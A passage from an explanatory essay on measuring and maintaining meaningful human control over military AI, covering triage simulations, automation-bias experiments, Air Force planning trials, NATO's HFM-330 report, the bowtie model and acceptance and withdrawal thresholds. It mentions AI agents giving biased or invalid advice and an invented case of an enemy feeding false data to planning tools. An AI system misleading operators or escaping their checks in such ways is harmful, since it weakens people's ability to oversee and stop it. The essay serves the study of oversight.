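| Soldiers tested | Upper limit on the failure rate if nobody fails | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 94% | 34% |
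| 21 | 13% | over 99% | 66% |
| 59 | 5% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that the soldiers are a random sample of future users and that one soldier's result doesn't affect another's. Eight volunteers from one unit, with the same training and habits, provide less evidence about future users than eight unconnected soldiers would. Testing one soldier eight times can't replace testing eight soldiers, because it mostly shows what that one soldier can do.

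### Sorting patients with an artificial partner

TNO's researchers have gone furthest in measuring control with a simulated hospital in a pandemic. A participant plays a doctor and sends each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, so some choices are moral. The setting is civilian, but it has the time pressure and scarcity of many military decisions. The simulation also lets researchers compare three ways of working with an AI agent: the agent advises and the participant decides, the two divide the patients between them, or the agent handles every patient by rules based partly on values the participant stated beforehand.

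van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried these arrangements with seven health professionals, who thought aloud as they worked and gave long interviews. The participants felt most in control when the agent only advised. When they shared the patients, they valued being able to overrule the division of work, but most struggled to keep track of everyone. When the agent decided alone and they could only watch, they felt neither in control nor responsible, even though it was applying their own stated values. They rarely read its explanations in any of the arrangements. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

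The professionals' feeling of control was unreliable even in the arrangement where it was strongest. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors" probably knew best, but the researchers had based it on the choices of ten people who were not experts.

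This study measured only how much control participants felt they had. They all also used the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the difference.

Van den Bosch and colleagues used the simulation to compare the three arrangements in a controlled experiment. Their 21 participants, none with a medical background, first sorted sixteen patients alone and then worked under each arrangement in random order. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. The researchers measured how much control participants felt, whether decisions followed the ethical guidelines, and whether decisions matched the participant's own values. An experienced ambulance nurse judged in advance which decisions would comply with the guidelines.

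| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Control that participants felt | No significant difference between working alone and any of the arrangements |
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | 54% overall. Best when person and agent divided the patients, next best with advice. The agent alone did no better than people alone |
| Match with the participant's own values | Close to zero throughout |

The questionnaire did not distinguish people who made every decision from people who watched an agent make them all. With about twenty participants, the study could have failed to detect a moderate difference. The questions were also part of the problem. One asked whether care had been well distributed, and people can be pleased with a result they did nothing to bring about. Interviews in the earlier study revealed a loss of control that these ratings missed.

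Compliance with guidelines did distinguish the arrangements, but it is an indirect sign of control. A participant who copied good advice without reading it would score well. Careful decisions could also score badly, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. Some participants seem to have sent a fit but seriously ill patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse, which broke the guideline for that patient but may have been better for the group as a whole.

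The values measure failed. Before the trials with the agent, participants said whether age, sex, family situation and profession should affect who gets a bed. The researchers then scored each decision from −1 (against those values) to +1 (in line with them). The average was −0.02 even when participants worked alone and made every decision themselves, so the measure can't detect human control. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their blunt questions, which did not make people reflect as a vivid case might have.

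*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports an experiment with a larger sample, 72 people who fought simulated fires. Control was higher with a less autonomous agent. Participants also agreed more with that agent, which fits the interviews with the health professionals.

Planting a fault in the machine tests human control better than any of these ratings, because it shows whether people can stop a machine that is going wrong. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, describes such a test with the triage simulation. Some participants worked with an agent that gave biased advice and no explanations. They had full authority over every patient but did not correct for the bias, and it affected the outcome.

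### Who follows wrong advice

Experiments on military decision aids have used far more people but have measured reliance rather than control. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

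People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The chance was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience, 25% in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The drop among those with the most background is based on fewer people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, which ran to nearly 0.9.

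Changing one's answer is not necessarily a mistake, however, because a person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Even with no time limit, participants got only about 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 50%. The better people did on the practice aircraft, the less often they switched.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0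 to 21.3), after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

The difference is substantial, but military education may not be the cause. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to many more people. The civilians also came from nine countries and did much worse in practice, getting 52% correct against the cadets' 77%. The adjustment accounts for practice scores but can't remove every difference between the groups.

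Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The trial counts are about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of those rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. It is much more likely that many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

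Trust questionnaires may not predict how often people follow an AI's wrong advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than civilians did (an average of 0.61 versus 0.59), but they followed its wrong advice about half as often.

Neither experiment measured control over a weapon or a team. Participants judged one picture at a time, always made the final decision, and harmed nobody when they were wrong. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert. Supervisors of a mostly reliable system are especially prone to these errors.

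### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI with working battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, in trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, operators and software developers spent two weeks building and testing tools. An officer in charge said machine support had greatly reduced decision time and improved decisions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025).

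Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported that in the second trial AI produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as teams without it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic press release with a more measured assessment at a conference days later.

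For the third trial, in September 2025, the U.S. Air Force again described shorter decision times and more options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the best of several AI tools made plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The scenario combined several services and was of a kind Air Force training doesn't usually cover, so the human planners may have been at a disadvantage. Using the best of several tools for the comparison also makes the machines look somewhat better.

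All these results concern speed, the number of options and accuracy. They are useful to a commander, but they don't measure control, and some of them raise concerns about it. A person reviewing 6,000 solutions within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, software would have to rank them, and its ranking would determine which ones the commander saw.

An invented example shows why accuracy is a poor guide to control. With tool A, 90% of plans are valid and planners catch half of the bad ones, so 5% of all plans are bad but still go ahead. With tool B, 96% of plans are valid, but the tool is so fast and so often right that planners no longer check it, so all of the 4% that are bad go ahead. B looks better on both speed and results. Then an enemy feeds false data to both tools, and the share of valid plans drops to 70%. If the planners keep their habits, the share of plans that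 are bad but still go ahead rises to 15% for A and 30% for B.

A future trial could measure this with little extra effort by slipping a few invalid plans in among the real ones. The organisers would record how many of these the staff reject, how long they take to do so and whether they act in time to stop the plan.

### Why a changed system needs new tests

A test result applies to one version of a system, used by certain people in certain conditions. In the second DASH trial, one small adjustment would have raised validity by at least twenty percentage points. But an update meant to improve one kind of recommendation can make another worse.

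Suppose 59 crews have tested a system and none has lost control, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5%. The manufacturer then updates the software that classifies targets. The 59 results still count only if the update can't affect anything the crews relied on, which is hard to argue for a classifier. Engineers can run the new version through thousands of recorded scenes overnight, but this tests only the machine, so they also have to retest it with crews. Crews who remember the old scenarios and their planted faults will do better than they should, so the force needs new scenarios or new crews, both of which cost money.

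A system that learns in service is harder to test because it may change the day after its test. A force can avoid this by switching off learning during operations, collecting the data, and releasing what the system has learned as a numbered version that testers can examine. The system then adapts more slowly, which is a disadvantage when an enemy changes tactics every week. Commanders may therefore sometimes accept a shorter test, but they should do so knowingly.

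Retesting also matters because people respond to what they hear about earlier tests. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is generally sensible, but if a force still calls a system "extensively tested" after a major update, its most careful users will rely on a version that nobody has tested. The force should drop the description after each major update until it has new test results.

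Some changes can be tested with fewer than 59 crews. A new colour on the map needs less testing than a new way of recognising targets. Engineers can begin with the exchanges between people and machine that the update affects, but they should still test the whole team together, because trouble may appear somewhere they did not expect. Eight crews would be too few to show that a new version is safe, but they would probably expose a fault that affects three crews in ten, and most forces could manage a test of that size after every major update.

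## NATO's seventeen candidate methods and the guidelines still missing

After eight crews have tried a new version of a system, somebody has to decide whether they kept enough control for the force to use it. An engineer can look up the limit for a brake or a pressure valve in a standard. NATO's closest equivalent for human control is the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the report of the four-year research task group HFM-330. The report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

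### What the task group proposed

The group sees meaningful human control as part of a sociotechnical system that people have to maintain through every phase of an AI system's life. On this view, a stop button gives an operator little control unless the operator is trained, has a working radio link and has few enough machines to supervise.

The report distinguishes types of control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. These types describe how control is arranged, not how much of it there is. A commander who has studied an area for a week and one who has glanced at a map for a minute may both exercise control beforehand, alone and indirectly. A designer still needs something like the six dimensions to distinguish their degrees of control.

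The report also separates three generations of AI: planning, search and control algorithms, then deep learning, then generative AI. The difference affects which methods will work, because an engineer can often predict what a planning algorithm will do by reading its rules, but a network that has learned from images has no such rules. People who use one have to rely more on tests and limits.

HFM-330 identifies 17 potential methods for keeping human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's press release, they range from design guidelines to metrics for situation awareness and training for organisations. Work by the group's members and other researchers shows roughly how mature such methods are.

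| What the method acts on | Example | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sample requirements for the six dimensions | HFM-330 drafted them and left the amounts blank |
| Design | Team design patterns | Experts have discussed scenarios and compared trial screens |
| Measurement | Ratings of felt control and of the match with a person's values | Volunteers have used them in simulations, with mixed results |
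| Training | Practice in conditions like those of the operation | Forces have long done this, mostly with other equipment |
| Organisation | Channels for reporting mistakes and losses of control | Boardman and McNeish propose them |

None of the trials in the design and measurement rows used a system in service, so "candidate" is a fair word for the 17 methods. The group hopes they will be a basis for further research. It also stresses that no solution suits every system, so each project will have to choose among the methods.

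To choose well, a project needs to know how much control each method adds. Testers could give half the crews a new display, leave the other half with the old one, and count how many planted errors each half stops. But methods affect each other. A display that shows how uncertain the machine's output is may add no control until crews have learned how to respond. Seventeen methods make 136 possible pairs, far too many to test, so designers need a way to identify which combinations matter.

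### The bowtie model

HFM-330's answer is a "holistic bowtie model". *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), co-written by several members of the task group, explains it step by step. The shape comes from the chemical industry, where engineers draw a dangerous event, such as a gas leak, in the middle of a page, with its possible causes on the left and whatever could limit the damage on the right.

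The model starts with a single agent, human or machine, that perceives a situation and acts to steer it towards a good outcome. Flemisch and colleagues define control as enough influence to bring a situation into a state the agent prefers, or to keep it there. Influence therefore counts as control only above a threshold, which the chapter doesn't specify. HFM-330's sample requirements leave the same kind of amount blank.

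The second step divides the agent's work into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It also allows for decisions that people can judge only in hindsight, since holding fire can turn out to be as wrong as firing. The third step adds more people, such as a tank commander who selects a target and a gunner who shoots at it. The fourth adds a machine with its own decision cycle, which may be much faster than theirs. The people and the machine then need a shared workspace, such as a steering wheel through which the driver and the car can each sense what the other is doing.

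In the fifth step, Flemisch and colleagues give the model its shape by placing at its centre the moments when a small change can tip a system into very different behaviour. Finally, they draw larger systems around the human-machine system: linked systems, organisations, societies, the Earth and space. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal layers run across all of these.

A designer could apply the model to a hypothetical automated gun that protects a coalition base from drones. The gun's software labels an ally's supply drone as hostile, and the operator has a few seconds to stop the gun. The designer would put that moment in the middle of the model.

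| Level | What leads up to the moment | What can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and gun | Training on false alarms, and a display that shows doubt | The operator stops the gun, and the system records what the screen showed |
| Linked systems | The drone's identification signal and its flight plan | A warning to other guns with the same software |
| Organisations | The decision to allow automatic fire | An inquiry, and perhaps a ban on that mode |
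| Societies | Each country's rules on opening fire | Compensation, or a change in the rules |

Somebody who fills in this table may notice that the ally can change its drone's signal without telling the gun crew, which a study of the operator's screen would probably miss. The right-hand column is useful too, because designers can easily forget to save the records an inquiry will need.

The bowtie is weaker than STPA for finding hazards, though, because STPA has rules for working out how each command could be unsafe. Flemisch and colleagues call their diagram a rough mind map that shows causes but not exact timing. It seems most useful early in a project, for deciding whom to invite and who will be responsible for each entry.

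The largest levels are less useful. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to keep every level in view, and they cite the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, in which large numbers of trading programs contributed to a sudden fall. The crash is a good reason to look beyond one machine and its user, but it's hard to think of anything the designer of a gun would change after considering a level as large as space.

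### What designers, testers and commanders can learn from existing guidance

Good guidance would let a designer know what to build, a tester what to accept and a commander when to stop using the system. The general requirements in the MITRE guide help designers. The main official documents and two recent frameworks cover more of a system's life, but unevenly.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, is the most specific of them about design. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator.

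The directive gives testers less guidance because it requires realistic tests but sets no minimum for the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that a weapon must allow. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but a supervised gun that defends a staffed base against very fast attacks is exempt. Because the directive applies to weapons, it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

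British policy has a different strength. As Boardman and McNeish quote it, responsibility for AI must rest on a "clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control, including its nature and limits. The Patriot crews would have benefited from a frank statement of limits. JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements the policy by requiring defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and projects to assess ethical risks. These requirements help establish who must ask whether control is sufficient, but they don't settle the question.

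In 2024 the IEEE Standards Association's research group on autonomy and AI in defence published a framework that divides a military AI system's life into nine stages, including procurement, testing, training and tactical use. The last stage, "review, reuse, and/or retire", provides for withdrawing the system, but a commander also needs to know what should trigger that decision.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) uses these nine stages to organise a toolkit of good practices. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark developed the toolkit from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. They define human agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, decide in time, and act in a way that can affect its use. HFM-330's description of control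 contains almost the same conditions.

The toolkit has four main recommendations: set limits on a system's use early, keep information flowing between people at different stages, train everyone involved, and adopt concrete plans for carrying out the practices. The AutoPractices Project argues that what people do at work shapes what broad principles come to mean. This is persuasive, since the Patriot crews' habits mattered more than the official requirement for "positive human control". But the toolkit is based on the participants' experience, not on trials of the practices. It isn't specific to any kind of system, and the project expects that it will need to change because of AI agents.

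| Guidance | What to build | What to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFM-330's sample requirements | Functions that support each dimension | Each project sets the amounts | No trigger |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Clear displays and controls | Realistic tests, with no minimum for human judgement | When an attack can't stay within the intended time and area |
| UK policy and JSP 936 | A stated means of control, with its limits | An assessment of ethical risk, with no fixed amount of control | Projects and commanders decide |
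| IEEE framework | Decisions for people at each stage | A stage for testing | A stage for review or retirement |
| AutoPractices Project toolkit | Limits that people set early | Suggested practices for testing | Suggested practices for review |

The middle column is the weakest. All five include the need for somebody to assess the system, but none contains a number for testers to use or a method for deriving one.

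### Thresholds for acceptance

Under HFM-330's sample requirement on time, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for an appropriately trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. The brackets mark the time as a value for the project to fill in, but the project also needs to specify how much training is appropriate. Otherwise, whenever crews lose control in a test, the contractor can reply that they weren't appropriately trained.

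Even a numerical requirement is not a complete rule. Suppose a ministry requires crews to stop at least 95% of a gun's mistaken attacks, and accepts the gun only if each of 59 crews stops one in a trial. If crews would miss 5% of mistakes in the long run, the gun has about a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁵⁹). But a gun with which crews miss only 2%, well within the requirement, would still fail about 70% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁹).

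The ministry could instead run 93 trials and allow one miss. The first gun would still have a 5% chance of passing, and the better gun's chance would rise from 30% to 44%. More trials would raise that chance further but cost more. Somebody therefore has to decide how many good systems to reject to keep out a bad one. The answer depends on how much harm a mistaken shot would do and on what would happen to the base without a gun.

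In a summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare, NATO's Science and Technology Organization called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. Metrics are necessary but not enough, because the two ministries in the example could measure the same crews in the same way and still reach opposite decisions about the gun.

### Handing over, withdrawing and updating a system

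Rules for handover have to cover how early the machine warns its operator, what the operator must know before taking over, and what the machine does in the meantime. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between two levels of automation in cars, where the car drives well enough that people stop watching it even though they still need to. At the lower level, drivers have to pay attention throughout the journey, while at the higher level they can do something else but must take over when the car alerts them.

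A military guideline could keep designers out of the valley by making them choose between giving the operator enough work to stay alert and building a machine that can wait safely until the operator has caught up. The base's gun can't wait while an attacking drone approaches, so its operator would need work between attacks, such as checking the labels of passing aircraft.

Commanders also need a rule for taking a system out of use. Suppose the ministry accepted the gun because crews lost control in 1% of missions, and the commander will suspend it if they lose control in two missions in any block of 50. If the rate is still 1%, there is a 9% chance that the commander will suspend the gun needlessly in a given block. If the rate has risen to 5%, there is a 72% chance that the rule will lead to a suspension. Waiting for a third loss of control would cut the chance of a needless suspension to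 about 1%, but the chance of detecting the increase would fall to 46%.

The rule also depends on honest reports. If crews report only half of their losses of control, the chance that two reports reveal the higher rate in one block drops from 72% to 36%. A force that reprimands every crew that makes a report will soon record few losses of control, however many occur, and the rule will stop working. Boardman and McNeish therefore have good reason to want a culture in which people can report mistakes and losses of control.

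Flemisch and colleagues argue that the later a system acts after people set its limits, the less certain the outcome becomes, until most of those concerned would no longer call it control. This may be a reason to give every set of instructions an expiry date. The machine would then stop on that date unless somebody renewed the instructions, even if nobody had reported anything.

Official guidance partly fills only one of these gaps, the one on updates. Directive 3000.09 requires further tests when a weapon changes after its operational trials, to confirm that critical safety features still work. But an update could leave those features intact and still make the weapon fire sooner than its crew expects, so the tests need to cover the crew's predictions as well as the software.

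During an operation, someone in the field will have to decide, perhaps within a day, whether a retrained model is fit for use. A modest guideline would be to keep the last tested version ready, so that a commander who distrusts an update can go back to it. But the crew would then need to practise with both versions, and an enemy may already have learned to fool the old one.

### Control in a coalition

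The loss of the Tornado was partly a coalition failure, because the American crew lacked the codes the allies shared. AI adds problems that sharing codes won't solve.

At the base, the country that owns the gun may allow automatic fire, while the country that owns the supply drones requires a person to approve every shot. Each policy may be reasonable by itself, but the second country's crews have to fly past a gun that their own rules would forbid. Flemisch and colleagues note that a system can be under meaningful control from some people's point of view and still behave in ways that others find unacceptable. The drone pilots might well see the gun that way.

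The allies could agree that the stricter rule applies at a shared base. This is simple, but it lets any one member limit how the whole base is defended, and people may be unable to approve every shot during a mass attack. The allies could also divide the airspace and set aside a corridor where the gun never fires automatically, but this would protect the supply drones only until the enemy found the corridor.

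Neither solution works unless the allies know how well the gun's operators keep control. The owner may refuse to share test results because they reveal weaknesses, or may have measured something else. The allies also need to test their systems together, and it may be unclear who in a coalition is responsible for that.

### Common rules and different circumstances

Calvert sees many apparently diverging ways of putting meaningful human control into practice and wants to bring them closer together. Common guidelines would save contractors from meeting different demands in each country. They would also make it harder for a ministry to lower its standards quietly when a project runs late.

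Shared guidelines would also make small trials far more informative. If one country tests eight crews and none loses control, it can rule out only failure rates above 31%. If eight countries each test eight crews on the same system, with the same scenarios and measures, and none of the 64 crews loses control, they can rule out failure rates above about 5%. This assumes the crews are similar enough to pool their results, which is more likely if they have had the same training.

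Boardman and McNeish doubt that any single approach could suit every application. They note that applications differ in, among other things, the system's purpose, its physical and digital surroundings, possible threats, time pressure and the risks of the system's behaviour. For example, a minimum of 20 seconds for every decision would be far too long for a ship's gun defending against a missile, and perhaps too short for a robot outside an occupied flat. Contractors may also treat a common minimum as a target, and if the standard is public, an enemy can plan an attack that leaves operators less time than the minimum.

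People also want control for different purposes. Van Diggelen (2024) cites five: making weapons safe and precise, ensuring that someone is accountable for them, respecting morals and human dignity, giving citizens a say, and keeping institutions stable. A gun that makes fewer mistakes without its operator might satisfy someone who cares mainly about precision, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill. No common threshold can settle that disagreement.

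These are strong objections to common numerical minimums but much weaker objections to common procedures. Every project could be required to state its minimum for each dimension, give its reasons, report how many people it tested, and name the person who can withdraw the system. A few rules could apply everywhere. For example, no force should record an operator's silence as approval or call an updated system tested because of results from before the update. The minimums would still differ between a mine-clearing robot and an air-defence gun, but an ally or a court could see who chose them and why.

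### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have had similar trouble agreeing on what to require. Boardman and McNeish collected the terms people use for the human role in autonomous weapons and found five adjectives, such as "meaningful" and "sufficient", and nine nouns, from "participation" to "agency", enough for 45 phrases. The chair of the UN expert group adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which doesn't specify who should decide how much judgement and control is appropriate.

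Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement on autonomous weapons. The meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort to set rules had "run aground", because governments made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

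If the talks do produce a text, even a non-binding one could help engineers, provided it made states say how they set their minimum levels of control and who checks them. The text is unlikely to contain the levels themselves, since even HFM-330's members, whose countries already cooperate closely, left those to each project.
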